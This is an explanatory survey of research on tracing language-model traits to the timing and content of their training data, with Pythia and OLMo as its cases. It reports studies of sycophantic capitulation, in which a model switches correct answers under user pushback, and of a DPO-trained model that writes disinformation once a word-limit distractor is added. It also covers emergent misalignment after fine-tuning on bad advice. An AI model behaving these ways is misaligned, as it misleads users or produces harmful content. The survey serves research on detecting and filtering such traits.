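# Linking diffuse traits of language models to the timing of their training data

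## Tracing the effect of one document by when it was seen

A language model is a program that, given a passage, assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it by running an enormous amount of text through it in some order and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows the order of the text, or even what the text was. A few open projects publish both, along with copies of the model saved during training, so a researcher can look up when a given piece of text entered training and compare the model before and after.

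The comparison works quite well for single documents, at least on average. It is much less clear that it works for broad traits such as toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a model's attitude toward AI, which probably come from a huge number of documents scattered across the whole training run. But any attempt to trace traits has to start from the document-level method, so the details of that method matter.

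### How a training run is laid out

At each training step, the software takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Developers typically raise it quickly at the start and then lower it over the rest of the run, and this schedule strongly affects what the model retains.

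Documents vary in length, but a batch needs sequences of equal length, so the software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces. Developers also shuffle the text, which makes timing informative. If chance alone put some sequences at step 10,000 and others at step 90,000, the two groups are alike on average, so a consistent difference in how well the model predicts them has to come from the timing. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) advise researchers who compare models to keep the training order identical so that recency doesn't distort the comparison.

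A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at a known step. Checkpoints take up disk space, so developers save them only occasionally, and all the text between two consecutive checkpoints forms a window. The published record may show exactly which batch came at step 41,317, but no copy of the model exists for step 41,316. Researchers therefore treat a whole window as if it had arrived at once. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes this approximation for a method that scores individual training examples. The method treats every example between two checkpoints as if the model had processed it at the earlier one.

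Large training runs also have stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a fully open model family whose pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens from a different mix that leans toward math, code, reasoning and instruction following, and then a shorter stage on long texts completes the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers. Preference optimization, commonly direct preference optimization (DPO), then trains it on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains it on tasks with checkable answers. Developers shuffle data within a stage but not across stages. A math problem in midtraining appears late because developers chose to put it there, so comparing it with an early web page gives little evidence about the effect of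 timing.

### The Pythia suite

Much of the work on exposure timing, the point in training at which a model saw a given piece of text, uses the models from *Pythia*. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 of them, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each version, every size went through the same data in the same order. The release includes a script that shows the contents of the batch at any training step.

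| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Sequences per step | 1,024 |
| Tokens per sequence | 2,048 |
| Tokens per step | 2,097,152 |
| Steps in the full run | 143,000 |
| Tokens in the full run | 299,892,736,000 |
| Regular checkpoints | every 1,000 steps (144, counting the untrained model) |
| Extra early checkpoints | 10, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 |
| Text in one regular window | 1,024,000 sequences, about 2.1 billion tokens |

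A Pythia window (last row) covers less than one percent of the run but still holds about a million sequences.

Repeated data and document packing complicate the use of this record. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it go through it about one and a half times. The software also packed documents together without a marker between them, so one sequence can contain the end of a recipe and the start of a court ruling, and the model uses both as context. The effects on Pythia that the literature attributes to a "document" are therefore effects of a packed sequence.

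### The missing counterfactual

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) developed the document-level method in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. The method estimates how much training on a text improves a model's predictions of that text. They call this effect memorization, a broader use of the word than reciting a passage by heart.

The outcome is the log-likelihood of the text itself, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average in nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The values are negative, and closer to zero is better. An average of -2.50 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8 percent.

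Borrowing terms from econometrics, Lesci and colleagues call training on a text the treatment and the step where it happens the treatment step, g. Write Y(c; g) for the log-likelihood of a text at checkpoint c if the model trained on it at step g, and Y(c; ∞) for the log-likelihood at the same checkpoint if the model never trained on it. The effect is then

effect at checkpoint c = average of [ Y(c; g) − Y(c; ∞) ], over the texts from step g.

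The first term is easy to measure. The second describes a model that doesn't exist, one from the same training run but without that text. Retraining without the text could produce it, but doing that for every text of interest would take far too much compute. Earlier researchers trained many models on different subsets of the data and averaged the results. This also takes a lot of compute, and it estimates what a type of model tends to memorize rather than how one particular exposure affected one particular model.

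Two obvious shortcuts can misestimate this effect. The first compares the text's log-likelihood before and after step g, but some of the gain would have happened anyway because the model is getting better at predicting text in general. The second compares trained texts with held-out texts, which the model never trained on, at a single checkpoint. This works only if the two groups are equally hard to predict, and they may not be, for instance when developers remove duplicates from the training set but not from the validation set.

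The difference-in-differences estimator combines the two. Let T be the average log-likelihood of the trained texts and H the average for the held-out ones:

estimated effect = [ T(c) − T(g−1) ] − [ H(c) − H(g−1) ].

Here g−1 is the last moment before the treatment. With real checkpoints it becomes the last checkpoint before the window.

In a made-up example, trained and held-out texts both average -2.50 nats per token before the window. At the next checkpoint, the trained texts average -2.42, a gain of 0.08, and the held-out texts average -2.47, a gain of 0.03. The model didn't train on the held-out texts, so their gain reflects general improvement. Subtracting it from the trained texts' gain leaves an estimated effect of 0.05 nats per token, so the typical probability of a correct token is about 5 percent higher than it would have been (8.9 percent instead of 8.5). Over a sequence of 2,048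 tokens, this adds up to roughly 102 nats. The true effect of a single exposure may well be smaller. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured 0.0221 nats per token in a controlled rerun of a midtraining stage.

Now suppose the held-out texts had been harder from the start, moving from -2.60 to -2.57. They still gained 0.03, so the estimate is still 0.05. Comparing the texts only at the second checkpoint would have given 0.15, which is three times too large.

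### What has to be true for the estimate to work

The estimator gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold.

*Parallel trends* is the assumption that, if the model had not been trained on the treated texts, it would have improved on them by the same amount as it did on the held-out texts. The two groups can start at different levels. The assumption would fail if, for example, the treated group were mostly computer code, the held-out group were mostly news, and the model were improving quickly at code during that window. Nobody can verify it directly, since it concerns a run that never took place. Random shuffling makes it believable, and a researcher can check whether the two groups moved together before the treatment step.

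The *no anticipation* assumption is that training on a text has no effect before the model sees that text. A model can't learn from a batch that hasn't arrived, but if it saw another copy of the text earlier, the "before" measurement already contains part of the effect. Lesci and colleagues used the deduplicated Pythia models to reduce the risk that duplicates would create spurious patterns.

The difference-in-differences estimate should also be more precise than the plain comparison between trained and held-out texts. If all the measurements have the same variance, and ρ is the correlation between a text's log-likelihood before and after, then its variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the plain comparison, which is an improvement whenever ρ is above 0.5. ρ should be high because texts tend to keep their relative difficulty, and at ρ = 0.9 the variance drops to a fifth.

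The method only estimates how much a window's texts gained, on average, from being in training. It can't estimate the gain for one chosen web page, because no other text is similar enough to serve as that page's counterfactual.

### What the method found on Pythia

Lesci and colleagues didn't need much data or hardware. From each window of 1,024,000 sequences, they sampled 100 by picking ten batches at random and ten sequences from each batch. They added 2,000 sequences from the Pile's validation set, which the Pythia developers confirmed they had not trained on. They then scored all 16,300 sequences at checkpoints throughout training, for six model sizes, on a server with a single graphics processor. The main analysis stops at step 95,000, when the first pass through the data ends, because every text after that is a repeat.

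Larger models memorized more and retained it for longer. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting effect. In the others, the effect shrank after exposure and leveled off after about 25,000 further steps. The pattern over training was similar enough across sizes that results from a 410-million-parameter model predict those from the 12-billion-parameter one fairly well. Studying the smaller model instead could save a lot of money.

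Whether early or late training data has the larger effect depends on when the effect is measured. At the first checkpoint after exposure, the effect was larger early in training than late, and it rose and fell with the learning rate. At the end of the first pass, the last windows of training had the clearest effect, and for many earlier windows the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both results. While it is high, each batch changes the model a lot, but later batches do too, and they overwrite the earlier changes. Late in training, each batch changes the model less, but little training remains to overwrite the change.

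That explanation is plausible, but the Pythia runs can't really test it. In each run the learning rate is a fixed function of the step, so a text's position in the training order determines the learning rate used when the model trains on it. Separating the two effects would require runs with different learning rate schedules.

### Why an earlier test found no effect of order

The Pythia paper had already tested whether the order of training data affects memorization, and found that it did not. The researchers had expected the model to memorize late text more, because it would have less time to incorporate that text into its general representation of language.

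By the paper's strict definition, a model has memorized a training sequence if, when prompted with the first 32 tokens, it produces the next 32 exactly. The paper applied this test to every sequence in the training data and counted the memorized ones in each batch, in training order. If memorized sequences turn up at a constant rate throughout the run, those counts should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for rare events that occur independently. The counts fit this distribution extremely well. The paper concluded that training order has little impact on memorization, and warned practitioners that moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training would not keep a model from memorizing it.

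Lesci and colleagues drew the opposite practical lesson, that text a model should use but not memorize belongs in the early batches. In a footnote, they attributed the disagreement to different metrics and statistics. They didn't go into detail, but the Poisson test could plausibly miss a real effect.

A test of reciting 32 tokens exactly can miss small effects, because the model must get every token right and an increase of a few percent in each token's probability will rarely change which token is most likely. Lesci and colleagues have some evidence for this in their appendix. When they measured the share of tokens the model guessed correctly instead of log-likelihood, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model was no longer detectable, even though that measure is less strict than an exact match of 32 tokens.

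The test also doesn't check whether the model could complete a string without having trained on that particular copy. A model can do this for some strings, such as license notices and other boilerplate. In shuffled data, such strings are spread evenly across the training run, which is the pattern a Poisson distribution fits.

The effect of a sequence's position in training is small, but it can be detected with enough sequences. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took training sequences from Pythia and OLMo models and correlated each one's likelihood under the finished model with its position in the training order. Later sequences tended to have higher likelihoods, but the correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01, ten thousand sequences give a test statistic of about 1, which is too small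 to distinguish from chance. A million sequences, the most the paper used, give about 10, which rules out chance as a serious explanation.

Their test also revealed an error in the public record. One popular model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia supposedly trained on deduplicated data, follows the order of the ordinary Pile instead (p = 10^-60). Lesci and colleagues had already dropped that model because its checkpoints didn't seem to match its data order. Anyone planning to rely on a published data order should probably run a check like this first.

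Later work supports the original expectation more than the original result. In *Hubble* (2025), which inserts chosen passages into the training data at controlled points, models given the passages only early in training did worse on memorization tests than models given them late. Biderman, who led the Pythia paper, now agrees. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the order-independence finding as an initial null result that better methods overturned. It adds that recency isn't the only factor, citing work in which models absorbed text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training.

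So when a model sees a text during training does affect the finished model, but only faintly. Detecting the effect took a fine-grained outcome and a great many sequences, even though the outcome was the model's prediction of those same sequences.

### From a document to a disposition

A disposition, or trait, is a tendency that a model shows across many prompts. A trait is diffuse if its cause is spread across so many training examples that removing any small set of them and retraining the model would leave the trait about the same.

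Sycophancy has the best evidence so far. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one form of it, where a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. They traced an increase in this behavior to the preference data for OLMo 3 but found no examples of it there. They describe the signal as "diffused across the entire dataset".

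Toxicity, a tendency to produce insulting or hateful text, is a less certain case. Some of its likely sources are easy to identify. Magnusson and colleagues include text from 4chan, Gab and a group of masculinist forums in their benchmark because it contains more hate speech than mainstream sources do. But a model also learns from rude text in ordinary comment sections and novels.

A model's attitudes toward AI include whether it describes AI systems as useful tools or as threats, and what it expects of them. Science fiction, news about layoffs, product marketing, research papers and forum arguments could each contribute a little, so the cause is likely diffuse, though this is a guess until somebody tests it.

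The Pythia paper studied gender bias, a trait of the whole model, by retraining part of the run with altered pronouns. Tracing such a trait using only the published training order is a different problem. In the document-level method, every text has its own outcome, so a single checkpoint supplies thousands of measurements, some for texts the model has trained on and some for texts it hasn't. A toxicity score describes the whole model, so each checkpoint supplies only one. If that score rises between steps 60,000 and 61,000, the model has trained on a million sequences in between, and the order alone doesn't show which of them caused the rise.

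## Testing whether a trait comes from many documents or a few

If a few hundred openly hateful sequences caused such a rise, a researcher could find them, look up when each one entered training, and apply the document-level method to them. This would not work if most sequences in the window each contributed a little, because there would be no small group to find. The first step is therefore to determine whether the trait is diffuse, and there are three tests for this.

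An audit searches the training data for texts that openly show the trait, relying mostly on keyword searches and a second language model acting as a judge. Audits need few resources but give weak evidence. Finding such texts doesn't prove that they caused the trait, and finding none rules out only causes that the judge could recognize.

In a removal test, an attribution method scores every training example by its estimated contribution to the trait. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring share p of the data, retrains the model and measures the trait again. Deleting text can change a model for unrelated reasons, so the researcher also trains a control model after deleting the same share at random:

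excess reduction at p = R(p) − S(p),

where R(p) is the level of the trait after random deletion and S(p) the level after deletion by score. Repeating this for several values of p gives a removal curve. For a concentrated trait, the excess is already large when p is a few percent. For a diffuse trait, it stays near zero until p is large.

A subset test trains models on random subsets of growing size. The resulting curve shows how much data it takes to produce the whole trait. It doesn't show how many examples are responsible, because a random half of the data contains about half of them whether there are 3,000 or 200,000. If a random 5 percent is enough, the data contains far more of the cause than training needs, and a removal test can fail even though every example is openly bad.

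Comparing models trained on different random halves of the data also helps show whether a trait comes from many documents or a few. If 11 examples are responsible, a random half contains 5.5 of them on average, give or take 1.7, so the models should differ noticeably. If 3,000 are responsible, a half contains 1,500, give or take 27, so the models should be similar.

### Sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data

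Blank and colleagues ran all three tests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly and had a simulated user dispute the answers, using 11 wordings of varying force. The sycophancy rate, which is the share of answers the model then changed to a wrong one, rose from 12.5 percent after SFT to 31.6 percent after DPO.

The DPO data consists of about 260,000 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. For 125,000 pairs, a strong model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen response and a weak model (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected one. This recipe is called delta learning. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are conversations with several turns.

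The audit started with the dataset's 10,000 multi-turn conversations, because only those can show a user objecting to an answer. A keyword search narrowed them to 2,453, stricter patterns left 257, and a judge model found 11 in which the user made a factual correction. Those 11 make up 0.004 percent of the dataset, and none shows sycophantic agreement. Typically the user asks for a fact that an earlier answer missed, both responses comply, and the chosen one is simply better.

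The model could still have learned a general preference for agreeing, which wouldn't require conversations of this form. To check, Blank and colleagues had a judge rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's stance. The judge found agreement in 5.9 percent of chosen responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time. So the overt content of the data, if anything, discourages sycophancy. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the audit with their own judge. It flagged under 1 percent of the data, and it flagged more rejected responses than chosen ones.

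Blank and colleagues also deleted up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring pairs, 23 percent of the data, but this had only a weak effect on sycophancy. In another test, they looked for a subset that would produce more sycophancy than a random one. Their selection method favors pairs where an instruction to yield to social pressure makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Under OLMo 3's training settings, a model trained on the top 25,000 pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The method did work on an older preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, so it can find such pairs when they exist.

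For the subset test, they trained on random draws from the delta-learning pairs. The two "share" columns below follow from their figures.

| Delta-learning pairs | Share of these pairs | Sycophancy rate | Share of the full increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the SFT model) | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 14.3% | 7% |
| 20,000 | 16% | 17.9% | 21% |
| 50,000 | 40% | 27.3% | 58% |
| 75,000 | 60% | 31.1% | 73% |
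| 100,000 | 80% | 33.0% | 80% |
| 125,000 (all) | 100% | 38.1% | 100% |

The increase is roughly proportional to the amount of data, as one would expect if nearly every pair contributed a little. (The paper's main text gives 35 percent instead of 38.1 for the last model.) But each run trained on its pairs only once, so a larger subset also meant more parameter updates, and this experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates.

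About 75,000 random pairs are enough to match the official DPO model's sycophancy rate. Blank and colleagues conclude that over 70 percent of the dataset could be removed without affecting sycophancy. That percentage is correct, but the 75,000 pairs all come from the delta-learning half. Much of the removed data is GPT-judged, and that data contributes less (training on it alone gave a rate of 21.1 percent). Within the delta-learning half, removing 40 percent of the pairs lowers the rate from 38.1 to 31.1 percent. The rate therefore depends on how many pairs are left, but very little on which ones.

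### How the gap between two teachers carries the signal

If no individual pair shows the behavior, the likely carrier is the difference between the two models that wrote the responses, called the teachers. DPO raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, compared with the model that training started from. This amounts to giving each response y an implicit reward,

r(y) = β ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

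where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant. When a single teacher C writes every chosen response and a single teacher R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is ln[ p_C(y) / p_R(y) ], which measures how much likelier C is than R to write y. The student therefore moves toward whatever C does more often than R.

Blank and colleagues approximate this reward by ln(s_C / s_R), where s_C and s_R are the teachers' sycophancy rates. Qwen3-32B has a sycophancy rate of 13.6 percent and Qwen3-0.6B has a rate of 0.6 percent, so their log-ratio is about 3.1. Across 15 students trained with different teacher pairs, the log-ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

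Reversing the labels on the same prompts and responses, so that the weak model's responses were marked as chosen, lowered the student's rate to 0.6 percent, 12 points below where it started. This student also did worse overall, scoring 39 percent on the full question set, compared with 58 percent with the original labels, partly because many of its answers were too wordy to finish within the length limit.

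The OLMo 2 teachers help separate the effect of the gap between two teachers' sycophancy rates from the effect of the rates themselves. Both teachers are far more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B, at 46.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 27.1 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, yet their students reached only 11.9 and 17.9 percent. The lower figure came from choosing the larger and less sycophantic teacher, so a general pull toward bigger models can't explain it. The fit has exceptions. Two small Llama teachers had nearly equal rates (26.3 and 24.2 percent), but their student still rose to 21.9 percent.

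The formula also doesn't explain why a preference for one model's recipes or code should change what the student does under pressure. It describes rewards for responses to the prompts in the dataset, where almost nobody objects to an answer. The question remains open, but the label reversal shows that the direction of the contrast matters a great deal, even though the pairs look neutral.

These results all concern post-training data. Ordinary pretraining text has no rejected alternatives and comes from a vast number of people rather than two models. When Blank and colleagues trained on the chosen responses alone, with the same next-token objective that pretraining uses, the rate rose only to 21.3 percent, less than half of DPO's increase. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also disputes that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, attributing most of it to pretraining and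 SFT. The OLMo 3 result shows that a trait can be diffuse, but whether the traits a model picks up in pretraining are diffuse needs separate evidence.

### A behavior that filtering does reduce

The attribution method that failed on sycophancy had already succeeded on another behavior. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a side effect of DPO in OLMo 2. Both before and after DPO, the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "no more than 50 words", the SFT model still refused, but the DPO model complied in 95 percent of attempts. Xiao and Aranguri call the added formatting instruction a distractor.

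Their method compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They collected 150 prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied with. They ran both responses to each prompt through the SFT model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant response's. They then averaged these differences over all the prompts to get a direction called the probe. For each training pair, they computed the same kind of difference by subtracting the rejected response's average from the chosen response's. Pairs score higher the more closely their difference aligns with the probe.

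The top-scoring pairs would have been easy to audit. In each of the five highest, the prompt asked for a crude or sexual story or for mockery of a public figure, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs (8 percent) and retraining cut the harmful response rate by 63 percent. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78 percent. More than a third of the behavior remained after filtering, so "concentrated" here still means thousands of examples. But removing 8 percent of the data reduced this behavior far more than removing 23 percent reduced sycophancy.

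The two cases aren't fully comparable. Xiao and Aranguri ran both responses through the SFT model, while Blank and colleagues took the DPO responses' activations from the DPO model, so their direction may include general differences between the two models. Fel and colleagues built a sycophancy probe using only the SFT model, and removing 30,000 pairs selected with it reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. The better score helped a little, but not enough to suggest that sycophancy is concentrated in a small share of the pairs.

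### A trait with more cause than it needs

Emergent misalignment falls somewhere in between. Training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45 percent of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned.

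Deleting a random 20 percent of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Deleting the 20 percent with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40 percent, a reduction five points larger than the one from random deletion. The difference was small mainly because plenty of bad advice was left, so it is weak evidence that the trait is diffuse. Every example in the data is openly bad advice, and a random 5 percent of it, about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as the full set, though 1 percent was not enough.

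The examples also differed in how much they contributed to misalignment. Training on the highest-scoring tenth of the data raised the misalignment rate by 20 points compared with training on a random tenth, and training on the lowest-scoring tenth lowered it by 20. Between these extremes, the rate mostly rose with the score. These results don't suggest a sharp line between examples that cause misalignment and harmless ones, so any fixed cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary.

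### Toxicity in documents and in tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about toxicity from pretraining. They trained a model with Pythia's 160-million-parameter design from scratch on one billion tokens of web text, a run small enough to repeat for each point on a removal curve.

They scored documents with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more:

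influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on example x, and training on x moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient ∇f, averaged over many toxic completions, points in the direction that makes them more likely. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for how easily the parameters move in each direction. The score is high when training on x pushes the model toward toxic completions. Computing H exactly is infeasible for a language model, so Coalson and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC.

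To measure toxicity, they generated 25 short completions for each test prompt and had Detoxify, an automatic classifier, rate each one from 0 to 1. Their main measure is the highest of each prompt's 25 ratings, averaged over prompts. Removing up to 10 percent of the documents, starting with the most influential, reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but also made the model much less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 21 percent, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13 percent. They did not compare this with removing documents at random, so part of the 33 percent reduction could come from training a weaker model.

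This flat curve could mean that toxicity is diffuse or that the attribution score is poor, and there is good evidence that the score is poor. Coalson and colleagues trained another model after replacing every document that Detoxify rated above 0.25 with clean text. Toxicity fell from 0.557 to 0.339, a 39 percent reduction, with almost no loss of fluency. Filtering with a plain classifier therefore worked better than removing half of the data by influence. Using Detoxify both to filter and to evaluate inflates the result, but a different classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity, still showed a 28 percent reduction.

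Influence functions have also done badly where the cause was known. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed 6,000 examples chosen by various methods.

| Method for choosing the 6,000 examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
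| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

All of the misalignment came from half of the data, and removing that half eliminated it. But a researcher with only the influence scores would have seen an excess reduction of less than two points and might well have called the trait diffuse. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that influence functions commonly score examples against a single output and can miss the broader concept behind it, which may be one reason for such failures. But Coalson and colleagues averaged over many toxic completions, so this can't fully explain their flat curve.

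They then improved the score by subtracting an example's influence on non-toxic completions, so that commas and common words no longer rank highly. The revised version also scores individual tokens instead of whole documents. It selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors from the documents with the most and strongest such tokens, up to 2 percent of all tokens. Training then penalizes the model for assigning high probability to the selected tokens. The toxicity figure for the 160-million-parameter model fell from 0.557 to 0.101, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell from 56 to 5 percent. Perplexity rose by only 4 percent.

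These numbers are much larger than anything on the removal curve, but the two aren't directly comparable. A penalty trains the model against toxic text, so it can push toxicity below the level the model would have reached without ever learning from that text. Skipping the selected tokens as prediction targets, with no penalty, is closer to removal. When Coalson and colleagues tried this on a 410-million-parameter model, toxicity fell from 0.571 to about 0.30, compared with 0.356 for the Detoxify filter and 0.14 with the penalty.

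Skipping 2 percent of the tokens removed nearly half of the toxicity by this measure. One explanation is that toxicity is spread across many documents but concentrated in a few tokens in each. A long discussion page might contain a single abusive comment. Deleting the page would discard thousands of harmless tokens, but keeping it would keep the comment too. If many pages are like that, removing whole documents will always be inefficient, even with perfect scores.

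The evidence only partly supports this explanation. The revised method changed both the score and the unit of removal, and it favored documents dense in toxic tokens, so some of the concentration may still be at the document level. Deleting whole documents by the revised score would help separate the effects of the two changes. For now, toxicity seems best classified as intermediate.

### Traits that the data only brings out

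Filtering can also fail because the trait didn't come from the data being filtered. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3's midtrained base model on 25,000 SFT examples and tracked seven behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods and removed the top 10 or 25 percent. Filtering clearly reduced only refusal. For the other behaviors, removing the top-ranked examples rarely worked better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 percent didn't make the model use such wording less often.

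Rosser and Lee then trained on coding problems alone, and most of the behaviors still appeared, though coding problems are unlikely to teach political opinions or a habit of presenting both sides. Their best guess is that midtraining had already given the model an assistant-like character with these habits, and that almost any SFT data brings it out. If so, researchers have to look for the cause in an earlier stage of training. The guess fits some behaviors better than others. Refusal didn't increase at all with coding data, and SFT did seem to teach the model to validate feelings, even though filtering couldn't remove that behavior. Validating feelings is therefore a reasonable candidate for a diffuse trait, at least in this scaled-down setup.

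The same explanation can't fully account for the sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated the sycophancy, which shouldn't have happened if any DPO training brought out a habit the model already had.

### Classifying a trait from the three tests

Before calling a trait diffuse, a researcher should rule out other explanations for a flat removal curve. The attribution score should first identify a known cause in planted data, as in Rosser and Lee's mixture. A training run on unrelated data should not produce the trait. If either check fails, the flat curve isn't evidence of diffuseness.

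Compute is a bigger obstacle in pretraining, where every point on a removal or subset curve requires a new training run. For the larger Pythia models, a researcher will often have only an audit of the data and removal tests on much smaller models. The cutoffs in the table below are rough because they come from a handful of cases.

| Test | Concentrated | Intermediate | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|
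| Audit | Overt examples, mostly among the top-scoring data | Overt examples in much of the data, or short overt passages in many documents | Few or no overt examples, or no more than in the data that training discourages |
| Removing the top-scoring 10 percent | Removes more than half of the trait, beyond what random removal does | Does somewhat better than random removal | Does about as well as random removal, even at 20 to 25 percent |
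| Random subsets | Do much less than a selected subset of the same size | Do less than a selected subset, though a small random one may produce the whole trait | Do as well as a selected subset, and the trait grows steadily with the amount of data |
| Closest case | Compliance triggered by a distractor (no subset test) | Emergent misalignment, and probably toxicity | Sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3's preference data |

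## Why a trait leaves no untreated comparison group

The obvious alternative to tracing a diffuse trait to single documents is to measure the trait at every checkpoint and estimate how each window of text between consecutive checkpoints changed it. A difference-in-differences estimate would require a comparison group that the text in the window didn't affect, and a trait has no such group.

### One score per checkpoint

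Lesci and colleagues had about 1.56 million measurements from 96 checkpoints, many of them for sequences the model hadn't trained on. A toxicity test run at the same checkpoints gives 96 scores, and anything the model trained on before a checkpoint may have contributed to that checkpoint's score.

A toxicity test uses many prompts, which makes its score more precise. Recording the result for each prompt separately doesn't create a comparison group, because the same model answers every prompt after the same training. The comparison requires the score of a model trained without the window's text, and a prompt could substitute for that model only if the text had no influence on the answer.

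Public health researchers often have only one series, such as the monthly injury rate in a country that passed a helmet law. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018) explain in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies* that if the law took effect on a known date, researchers can extend the earlier trend past that date and compare it with what happened. This comparison accounts for slow trends, but it doesn't rule out the effects of other events around the same time, such as a new cycling campaign.

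Pretraining fits this design badly. Shuffling spreads toxic text over the whole run, so the text has no start date and there is no earlier trend to extend. The switch from pretraining to midtraining has a known date, but developers change many parts of the data mix at that point, and often the learning rate schedule too. Any of these changes could cause a jump in the trait score.

The no-anticipation assumption fails for the same reason. For a single document, a researcher can check that the model hasn't already seen it. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for passages of 40 or more words that also appeared in their test documents, and replaced 156 documents as a result. A researcher can't do this for rude text, because by step 60,000 a Pythia model has trained on 61 million sequences, and the rude ones have already affected the "before" score. The only checkpoint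 from before the treatment is the untrained model, which produces random tokens and has no traits worth measuring.

### A training run with a comparison group built in

Banaei and colleagues avoided these problems for documents by building the comparison group themselves. They reran the midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens. Before the run, they collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly from arXiv (a repository of research papers), Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict. The researchers flipped a coin to decide which one to insert into the training data.

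The inserted documents replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens, and everything else stayed in its original position. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, had already released its own run of this stage with the same data order. The model from that run served as the control.

A document's gain is its average log-likelihood per token under the rerun model minus the same quantity under the control model. The effect of insertion is the inserted document's gain minus its held-out partner's gain. Across the 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the inserted one went in only once, the effect averaged 0.0221 nats per token, and the inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4 percent of them.

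One document's gain is still weak evidence that the model trained on it, because the effect varies widely between pairs (its standard deviation, 0.0309, is larger than its average). With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the held-out documents, the method detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 16.5 percent, mostly because short, formulaic StackExchange posts are easier to detect.

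Groups of documents are much easier to detect. Over 13 pairs, the standard error of the average effect is 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086. The expected effect is 2.6 times as large, so a test at the 5 percent level would detect it 80 percent of the time. Thirteen pairs are enough only if the reference is the exact control model. If it is the public checkpoint from before midtraining, the test requires 87 pairs.

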